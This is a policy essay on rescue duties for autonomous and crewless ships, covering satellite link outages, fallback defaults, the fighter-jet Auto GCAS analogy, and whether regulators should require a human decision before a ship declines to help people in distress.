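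Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan (2026), in *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships*, measured Starlink satellite internet on one ship near the Bahamas and another in the Adriatic. A signal took about 20 milliseconds to travel from the ship's antenna to the network's ground connection and back, and typically a few milliseconds more over the ship's own network. A ship travelling at 14 knots moves 14 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. The antennas reported 44 outages in 83.5 hours on the first ship, about one every two hours, and 364 in 131.7 hours on the second, about one every 22 minutes. Most outages lasted a second or less. The longer ones included one of about six seconds in port, where a bridge probably blocked part of the sky.

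A six-second outage would not affect a decision to divert, but it could affect the last metres of an approach, because a ship moving at two knots travels six metres in that time. An operator steering by camera needs software that keeps the ship from touching anyone during an outage.

Both ships were fairly close to land and carried several antennas, so an outage on one antenna did not necessarily interrupt the connection. Conditions in mid-ocean may be worse because signals pass from satellite to satellite before they reach the ground. *Democratizing LEO Satellite Network Measurement* (2023) includes measurements from a yacht near the Seychelles, in the same ocean as the fishing boat. For 42% of the measurement period, the yacht's signals took at least 150 milliseconds longer than its best time. The network has changed considerably since then, and even this delay is well below the roughly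 one second that remote pilotage specialists thought might be unacceptable.

Long outages matter far more to a rescue than short ones, but these studies provide little evidence about them. The two cruise ships provide nine days of data in total. Even if neither had an hour-long outage in that time, the data would still be statistically consistent with one every three days. Storms can damage antennas, fires can cut their power, and attackers can jam the signal. If communications fail after a security incident, IMO's Code calls for a suitable fallback state until secure communications return. This leaves designers to choose what the ship does about a person in the water.

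The table compares three simple defaults at different moments.

| When the link fails | Carry on as before | Stop and wait | Keep helping from a safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after passing a swimmer | The ship is 14 nautical miles away after an hour | The ship stops up to three kilometres away, out of the swimmer's reach | The ship returns to the mark and searches |
| On the way to a distant alert | The ship arrives, if it had already turned | Nobody arrives unless the centre sends another vessel | The ship arrives and can drop a raft or supplies |
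| Upwind of a raft | The hull may hit the raft | The hull may drift onto the raft | The ship moves clear and stays nearby |
| With survivors on board | The ship takes them to port | The survivors wait at sea without medical advice | The ship has nobody left to help and needs a port chosen in advance |

Stopping, usually the safe choice for a machine, is the worst or joint worst option in three of the four rows. Carrying on is good for survivors who are already on board but terrible for a swimmer. The software therefore needs a different default for each stage of a rescue, and it has to detect which stage it is in.

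An autonomous ship needs to distinguish a broken link from an operator who does not answer. If the link works but the operator does not answer, the ship can alert a second operator after perhaps a minute, and then the rescue coordination centre. If the main link is down, a slower one may still work. At 2.4 kilobits a second, the speed of an older satellite phone, a 20-kilobyte still picture would take a little over a minute to send. This is too slow for steering but fast enough to ask the master whether a shape is a person. The ship could also broadcast a spoken message to vessels and aircraft within ordinary radio range.

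If an autonomous ship cannot reach a human operator, standing off can endanger the person it is trying to rescue. An hour's wait for the link is much safer than an approach by software alone for someone in a dry raft, but almost certainly fatal for someone losing consciousness in water at 5°C. In the second case, the ship should approach if a successful recovery is more likely than the person surviving until the link returns. However, the chance of a successful recovery is nearly unknown, and nobody can measure the person's chance of survival from a camera. A company could reasonably set a standing instruction to approach in this one situation, at very low speed and with the propeller stopped near the person.

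### Aircraft that act before the pilot can

Some fighter aircraft already act before a person can decide. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says pilots need the system because hard turns can make them black out or lose all sense of which way is up, and because they may focus on a target and forget the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilots' deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

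According to Defence Blog, a military news site, the aircraft ground-collision avoidance system Auto GCAS needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who passed out in an F-16 and was saved when the system flew the aircraft away from the ground. He would have died if the system had needed his agreement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 that was reportedly upside down when the system took over. The jet finished recovering about 2,600 feet above the ground.

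The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory claims the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. These figures come from the organisations that developed the system, and a count of saves leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, the record is good evidence that software should sometimes act first when a person is too slow or unconscious.

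The comparison with the aircraft supports letting a crewless ship make its first turn without waiting for approval, but it gives weaker support for letting the ship act alone after that. An operator asleep at the desk is in some ways like the trainee pilot, and waiting for either to respond could be fatal. But the aircraft can rely on a map to locate the ground, while the ship may be reacting to a shape on a thermal camera that is usually foam. Pulling up is also right in nearly every case, takes seconds and returns the aircraft to the pilot. A ship that turns back is starting a rescue that may last all night and involve other vessels and several casualties.

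Auto GCAS and an autonomous ship differ most in how the override should work. A pilot who wrongly overrides Auto GCAS is likely to die, so pilots have strong reason to use the override carefully, and it can be a single quick action. An operator who wrongly cancels a ship's turn towards a person in the water faces no physical danger from the mistake, and that person may never appear in any record. The operator should be able to stop the propeller or avoid a collision just as quickly, but cancelling a rescue should take longer.

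## The case for requiring a human decision at higher levels of autonomy

An operator who can cancel a ship's turn may not make a single decision during a rescue. A stricter law would require a human decision whenever a ship sails with nobody on board. The argument for this law has five premises.

1. Rescue decisions can cost lives, and nobody can undo them.
2. They turn on circumstances that no designer listed.
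3. With no crew on board, nobody is left to notice and correct a wrong decision.
4. Someone must be answerable for a refusal to help.
5. A competent person with enough time and information decides better than the system alone.

Regulators should therefore require a human decision when no crew is on board.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A law can require a decision without giving the person enough time or information to make it well. The argument also needs the premise that someone with enough time and information will be at the desk when the alert arrives.

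### Decisions nobody can undo

A ship that sails past a swimmer may never find them again, and a hull that drifts onto a raft can kill everyone in it. A master with poor judgement endangers only the people near one ship, but a company may install the same software across its fleet. If the software's alarm threshold is too high, twenty ships could sail past the same kind of swimmer without raising an alarm, perhaps for months before anyone notices.

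Waiting for a human decision can also cause irreversible harm. If high stakes alone required a human decision, a fighter aircraft could not pull up automatically to avoid a crash when its pilot is unconscious. High stakes are a reason to choose carefully between a person and software, but they don't show which is safer.

A supporter could reply by limiting the premise to the steps that are hardest to reverse, such as sailing on, going alongside and ending a search. The premise gives some reason to ask a person before taking those steps, if that person is likely enough to correct the software.

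### Circumstances no designer listed

The crew of the fishing boat might wave the container ship away because a drifting net would foul its propeller. A survivor might shout that two others paddled off on a hatch cover an hour ago. Coito wrote in 2021 that people will probably need to be able to override a ship's systems until the technology can better handle the "virtually unlimited fact patterns" a master meets at sea. He was discussing crewed ships, but the point applies at least as well to uncrewed ones. He also quotes Scott MacKinnon and colleagues, who think people must stay involved to handle events the designers did not anticipate.

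One objection is that masters have no list of these circumstances either, and most have never carried out a rescue. Software also no longer needs such a list. A program that learns from examples can respond to cases nobody wrote down, and general-purpose AI models can describe an unfamiliar scene and suggest what to do.

The best reply is that real rescues provide few examples for training or testing, so it is hard to know how well such a model would choose. Designers could program the software to stop at a safe distance and call someone whenever a case is unusual. This sensible precaution works only if the software recognises that the case is unusual. A program that mistakes the waving fishermen for people asking the ship to come closer will not call anyone. This is a reason to have a person look at the scene before the ship goes in, even if the software reports nothing odd.

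### Nobody on board to notice

On a conventional ship, a cook taking out the rubbish may see a flare that the officer on watch has missed. If the software on a crewless ship mistakes the flare for a reflection, nobody is on board to notice the mistake.

However, people elsewhere may notice the mistake. If the container ship ignores the fishing boat's alert, the rescue coordination centre can see from the ship's reported positions that it has not turned, and can call the operations centre. The premise is therefore weak when someone else already knows about the emergency, but much stronger when only the ship's own camera has detected a swimmer, because nobody ashore knows there is anything to check.

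The premise also applies mainly to crewless ships that software controls while nobody watches closely, because a remote operator who is steering may well notice a mistake. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, expects few such ships. He is a vice-president of ABS, a classification society with a commercial interest in autonomy that looks manageable, and he describes the industry's focus as moving from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. If he is right, most crewless ships will have somebody ashore who could notice a mistake, and the danger is that this person will be watching another ship when it happens.

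### Answering for a refusal

In 2011 a boat carrying 72 people drifted off Libya for about two weeks, and 63 of them died. An inquiry for the Council of Europe found that the Italian rescue centre had broadcast the boat's position, but nobody in the area had rescued the people aboard. Many people knew about the boat, but it was hard to establish who should have gone to help. Crewless ships could make that even harder, because a rescue centre might call five of them without learning whether any person had heard.

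The Comité Maritime International (2024) raised a related worry in a submission to IMO's legal committee. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, shipowners in most countries have to pay for damage only if they or someone working for them was at fault. The victim of a collision with an autonomous ship may therefore get nothing if everyone involved can show that they took reasonable care. The submission starts from the principle that victims should be no worse off than after a similar accident with a conventional ship.

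However, someone can be answerable for a decision without having made it. Under several treaties, owners already pay for pollution up to a limit, whether or not anybody was careless. IMO records that one state at MSC 111 raised the possibility of such strict liability for ships at higher levels of autonomy. The Comité points out that some legal systems, including those based on the Napoleonic Code, can treat a defective object as at fault, so the owner pays even if nobody could have known about the defect.

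Compensation is a better remedy for a collision than for a refusal to help. A ship that sails past a sinking boat did not sink it, and under the Salvage Convention the owner is not liable if the master fails to assist. Countries such as the United States punish the failure as a crime, so there must be a person to charge. Compensation also does not give the families of the dead the explanation they may want.

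These are good reasons to name a person who must answer for every refusal. They are weaker reasons to make that person decide at the time, since whoever signed the alarm threshold could answer for its results. But unlike a master who looked at the clip, whoever signed the threshold could fairly say that they had never heard of the swimmer.

### Masters who did not help

The claim that people make better decisions than software matters most to the argument, but there is little evidence for it. In One Sea's white paper, Kalevi Tervo of ABB, which makes ship automation, says that people and intelligent technology now work better together than either could alone. This is a manufacturer's opinion about working with technology in general. The simulator studies of remote supervision found that people did better when they had more time, but they did not compare people with software in a rescue.

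Some well-known cases count against the premise.

- In 1912, officers on the *Californian*, a steamer that had stopped among ice, saw rockets on the night the *Titanic* sank. They told the captain, who was resting, and he did not come to the bridge or have anyone wake the radio operator. The British inquiry thought the ship could have saved many lives. An official reappraisal in 1992 doubted that it could have arrived in time, but agreed that the crew should have responded.
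- In 1988 the captain of the *USS Dubuque*, a US Navy ship, gave food, water and directions to a drifting boat of Vietnamese refugees and then left. Dozens of the people who had set out on the boat died before fishermen rescued the rest. A court martial convicted the captain of dereliction of duty.
- In 2007, 27 men clung to the walkway of a tuna pen that a Maltese tug, the *Budafel*, was towing across the Mediterranean. The captain let them stay on the pen but would not take them aboard. According to press reports, the company feared losing a catch worth about a million dollars. The Italian navy eventually picked the men up.

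Commercial pressure is clearest in the third case. A diversion usually costs little, but having survivors on board can be very expensive. In 2020 the tanker *Maersk Etienne* took 27 people aboard at Malta's request and then waited more than five weeks for a place to land them. Suppose the container ship costs $40,000 a day to run. Sailing 40 nautical miles to the fishing boat and back, with an hour to recover the survivors, would cost about $13,000. Waiting five weeks would cost $1.4 million.

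Masters may also fear prosecution for helping. An Italian court tried the captain of the *Cap Anamur* for bringing rescued people into Italy and did not acquit him until five years after the rescue. Halog notes that the same court considered the duty to assist so fundamental that two states could not set it aside by treaty. That should reassure masters, but one who has read about the trial may still hesitate to help.

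A supporter can answer that the premise applies only to a competent person with enough time and information. The *Californian*'s captain could have learned more by getting up to look, but the tug's captain could see the men on the pen. The premise is false in cases like his unless "competent" also means willing to help, which a certificate of competence cannot guarantee.

Software would remove some of these problems, because the ship could turn without anyone getting out of bed or risking an argument with the owner. But the company that pays for the delay also buys the software, and it could set a high alarm threshold to avoid diversions. An outsider would find this harder to discover than a captain's decision to sail on.

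These cases cannot show whether people or software would do better overall. Inquiries examine notorious failures, many ordinary rescues go unreported outside the shipping press, and nobody can count the people whom ships passed without recording it. A master ashore might also behave differently from one at sea. A manager worried about fuel may work down the corridor, and a person on a screen may be easier to ignore than one beside the hull. But the operations centre can record every call, and colleagues can overhear a refusal to help.

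### Two distress calls and one ship

Suppose the container ship is heading east when it receives two alerts within a minute. The fishing boat with six people is 40 nautical miles to the south, and two people who abandoned a burning yacht are in the water in life jackets, 30 nautical miles to the north. At 12 knots, the ship could reach the yacht's crew in two and a half hours or the fishing boat in three hours and twenty minutes. If it went north first and spent half an hour there, it would reach the fishing boat after nearly nine hours, probably too late.

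Simple rules are quick to apply, but they may conflict. If the nearest people are to the north and the largest group is to the south, "nearest first" and "most people first" lead to different destinations. A better rule would be based on how many more people are likely to survive if this ship comes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each person on the fishing boat has a 90% chance of being alive when the container ship arrives, and each person from the yacht has a 50% chance. Going south would save 5.4 people on average, and going north would save one. Now suppose a second ship can reach the fishing boat after five hours, when each person's chance of being alive has fallen to 80%. That ship would save 4.8 people on average, so the container ship would add only 0.6 by going south. If nobody else can reach the yacht's crew, the container ship should go north.

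This depends on the second ship being able to lift people aboard. If s is the chance that it can, going south adds 5.4 − 4.8s people. Going north adds one person, so north is better only if s is more than about 92%. Before the container ship commits to a course, someone should ask the second ship's master what recovery equipment is on board. Software could ask too, but a person might notice from a hesitant answer that the other master would rather not go.

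Most of the premises hold in this case. A wrong choice may kill people, a designer could not have listed the important facts in advance, and the families of those left behind will want to know who chose. The claim that nobody is left to notice is weaker, since the rescue coordination centre probably has both alerts. The centre may also know more than the master about other ships, so its coordinator may be the best person to make the choice. But if the two emergencies are in different rescue regions, each region's centre may ask for the ship, and the master has to choose between them.

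The case also shows a flaw in the option that lets software start to help but allows only a person to decline. When the ship turns south to help, it also starts to decline the call from the north, so it cannot follow the rule literally.

A ship that needs a human decision can still avoid wasting time while it waits for one. Suppose the master needs ten minutes to choose which of two groups to rescue first. If the ship waits, it reaches both groups ten minutes later. If it turns at once towards the group that the software ranks as more urgent, a correct guess causes no delay, while a wrong one delays the other group's rescue by about twenty minutes, because the ship has to come back. If a minute matters equally to both groups, turning at once is better on average whenever the software's choice matches the master's more than half the time. The software would have to mark the heading as provisional,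 because otherwise the master may simply accept the software's choice.

There may be no right answer, and two sensible masters could choose differently, each with good reasons. A rule that governments publish in advance might be fairer, because it would not depend on people's nationality or the value of the yacht. Testers could also check software for bias by giving it a thousand pairs of alerts that differ only in nationality, whereas a master who knew about such a test would probably behave well during it. The case for a human choice here rests more on having someone find out the missing facts and answer for the result than on better human judgement about whose life comes first.

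### What should trigger the requirement

The argument's conclusion is limited to ships with no crew on board, but most of its premises also apply to crewed ships. Rescue decisions can lead to deaths on any ship, and an officer on watch can also miss a swimmer because software classified the alarm as foam. Only the premise that nobody on board is left to notice such a mistake depends on the level of autonomy. A regulator could base the requirement on something other than that level.

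| Rule tied to | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of autonomy | A person decides whenever no crew is on board | Easy to check | Misses alarms that software dismisses on crewed ships |
| Function | A person decides on every refusal to help, on any ship | Follows the decision wherever people are | Treats doubtful and obvious cases alike |
| Stakes | A person decides whenever a life may be at risk | Directs attention to the worst harm | Software may have to judge the stakes first |
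| Outcome | The ship responds correctly to 95% of staged alerts within three minutes | Leaves room for better methods | Nobody need answer for a particular refusal |

A rule based on the level of autonomy has the advantage that an inspector can easily check whether anyone is on board. A company might try to avoid the rule by putting one technician on the ship. The MASS Code makes this expensive because the master should then be on board as well. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that IMO's committee reaffirmed this provision. But being on board does not make a sleeping master aware of a dismissed alarm.

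A rule for each function fits the Code better. One of the Code's principles is to address matters "at the functional level", and IMO applies its provisions to each autonomous function even if people on board handle the others. A rule for refusals would therefore cover the camera software even on a ship with twenty crew. The main problem with such a rule is that nobody could review every patch of foam the software dismisses, so it would have to start at some confidence score.

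A rule based on stakes sounds sensible, and the Code already has a version of it, in which the number of safeguards should be proportional to the risk. The Code's general paragraph on risk assessment lists risks to people on board, the environment and the ship itself. It does not mention people in the water, although the Code elsewhere counts "persons in distress" among the third parties a ship may deal with. An assessment that followed the paragraph literally could give a low risk score to a ship with no one on board that sails past a swimmer. IMO could fix this by adding people in distress to the list. The other weakness is harder to fix. The rule cannot take a life at stake into account until someone has identified a shape in the water as a person, and if software makes that identification, it also determines whether the decision goes to a human.

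A regulator could instead set an outcome and let the company choose between software, people or both. This suits a code that aims to be goal-based and technology neutral, and it would reward a company that found something better than a tired operator. Real rescues are too rare to show whether a company is meeting the target, so testers would have to stage them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an arrangement that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 85% of the time, at the 5% significance level, they would need about 140 staged alerts for each. For 97% and 94%, they would need about 750 for each. A company could also meet a 95% target without anyone being able to explain why the other 5% of decisions were wrong.

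A refusal to help is probably the best trigger for requiring a human decision, whether or not the ship has a crew. The absence of a crew is still a good reason for stricter terms, such as a shorter time limit for the human to respond and a default that keeps the ship helping if nobody answers. A test could then check whether the human decision improves outcomes.

### Who wants what

Few of the organisations involved have clearly asked for a human decision in every rescue. They disagree more about what the ship must be able to do and who is responsible for it.

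Rescue organisations care most about getting people out of the water. IMRF's *IMO* (2025), the rescue federation's account of the June 2025 session, calls for recovery equipment that works "remotely or autonomously", so the federation does not appear to object to software controlling it. The federation also planned a paper asking MSC 111 to clarify the position of ships without crew, but IMO's report on MSC 111 lists no such paper under the federation's name among those on autonomous ships.

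Seafarers' unions and shipmasters' associations come closer to calling for a mandatory human decision. Their international federations joined the Nautical Institute, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom in a draft submission to IMO, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025). The draft makes the master responsible in every mode of operation and calls for enough staff to respond effectively to emergencies. It also says that remote operators should only have tasks they can carry out safely and effectively from shore. The draft still has its editing marks, so the final submission may have differed.

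That last provision could be stricter than requiring a human decision. If a remote operator cannot safely bring a ship alongside a raft using cameras, the ship might need a crew aboard, even if someone ashore has considered the approach carefully. The sponsors also wanted IMO to wait until the experience-building phase before considering whether one master could be responsible for several ships. An earlier IMO working group had supported such an arrangement in principle but had not settled the conditions. The worry that one master could face several emergencies at once is reasonable, even though unions also have an interest in protecting jobs.

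Industry groups accept a human role but are wary of rules that fix it too early. In its white paper, One Sea expects master mariners ashore to monitor autonomous ships and says safety rules will have to formalise when people intervene in a major incident. Its examples, collisions and ships at risk of being overwhelmed by the sea, concern the autonomous ship's own emergencies. For the experience-building phase, One Sea proposed standardised data, strict timelines and a search for barriers to adopting technology. In *Autonomous Ships*, the shipowners' association BIMCO commits itself to a common understanding of the risks and opportunities, which is compatible with almost any rule.

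The states at MSC 111 did not agree on how much human oversight to require. IMO records a call for effective human oversight in every mode of operation, but also a view that the Code should not create unintended barriers while technology and experience are still developing. Another view was that many developing countries lack the expertise and institutions to oversee these ships. A flag state with a few inspectors could check whether a ship has a named master, but would struggle to judge 140 staged alerts.

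Legal scholars have mostly asked who owes the duty to assist and what equipment it requires. Coito expects ships to need a human override, which is a weaker requirement than human approval of each decision. Halog's argument for rescue equipment would apply equally if software made every choice. Both positions are compatible with requiring a human decision, but neither fully supports it.

### When the responsible person has no real control

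One objection to any requirement for a human decision is that it can leave operators blamed for a system they barely control. Suppose an operator supervising six ships gets an alarm, has 40 seconds to look at a blurred clip, and rejects the alarm, although the clip shows a swimmer. The record names the operator but may barely mention the company that assigned six ships to one person or the supplier that set the alarm threshold. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, because the person absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

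Liability law could encourage claimants to blame the remote operator. The Comité Maritime International expects a remote operator to have a status similar to that of a conventional master or officer on watch, so the shipowner would normally pay for the operator's negligence. A claimant who sues a software developer or equipment maker instead may have to prove what went wrong years earlier and how it caused the damage. It is often easier to show that an operator pressed the wrong button, so the case may centre on the operator even if the claimant only wants the owner's insurance to pay.

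The best reply is that the problem exists even without a mandate. The Code already makes a human master responsible at all times, including for decisions that software makes while the master is attending to something else. Requiring the software to refer the most serious decisions to the master at least gives them a chance to influence decisions they will have to answer for. This reply fails if the master gets only a button to press and 40 seconds to decide.

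A mandate should therefore require the company to provide the conditions for a real decision, and hold it accountable when it does not. If the operator was supervising more ships than approved, or the clip arrived too late, investigators should start with whoever arranged the watch. Operators should also be able to declare that they cannot safely supervise another ship without losing their jobs. IMO's Code helps a little by providing that software should be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it, and that these organisations should have ways to ensure accountability.

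Some failures will be nobody's fault. For example, the Comité points out that a satellite link may fail in a way that neither the operator nor the owner could have foreseen or prevented. Strict liability for the owner would reduce the need to find a careless person after every accident, though covering a failure to rescue would require new law. Owners should also not be able to escape liability by contract. BIMCO has published a standard contract for outside managers to operate autonomous ships, so the operator may work for a different company. In the Comité's view, letting an owner avoid liability for a ship by contracting out control of it would be a major change to maritime law.

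### When the software improves

A fixed rule could also outlast the technical limits that justified it. Suppose that in 2036 software makes the right decision for 97% of people in the water and operators do so for 95%. Requiring an operator to decide would then lead to more deaths, even if the operator answered at once. Removing the rule might take years, because states would have to agree to amend a treaty, and organisations that represent operators would have reasons to resist.

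A review date is the simplest protection. If IMO adopts a binding code in 2030 and it takes effect in 2032, as planned, states could review the requirement for a human decision in 2035 and every three years afterwards. They would have to decide in advance whether the requirement lapses or continues if they can't agree, because the side that prefers that outcome could get it by delaying. There may be very few real rescues by the first review, so experience alone is unlikely to give either side enough evidence.

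Performance tests could help show whether software needs a human check when recognising people in distress. Testers would give the same staged alerts to software alone and to software with an operator, under the conditions in which the ship will sail. If software alone did at least as well, the flag state could drop the human check on that decision for that type of ship, but keep it for the approach. IMRF's *Considerations on the need for performance standard(s) for AI systems* describes a paper before IMO's safety committee that calls for formal standards for AI in marine equipment, to ensure reliability and human control. Those standards could include the tests.

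The company would have to repeat at least part of the test after a software update, because an update might improve detection at night but make it worse in fog. Operators would also need retesting, especially if they had grown used to accepting whatever the software suggested. A company could train its software on the staged alerts, so the testers should keep some of them secret.

Even when tests show that people no longer improve a decision, someone still needs to answer for it. If software eventually chooses better than any master, the family of a person whom a ship left behind should still be able to find out who allowed the software to make that choice and on what evidence. The requirement for a person to approve each refusal could then end, but a named person would remain responsible for the software's instructions and for suspending them when they go wrong.
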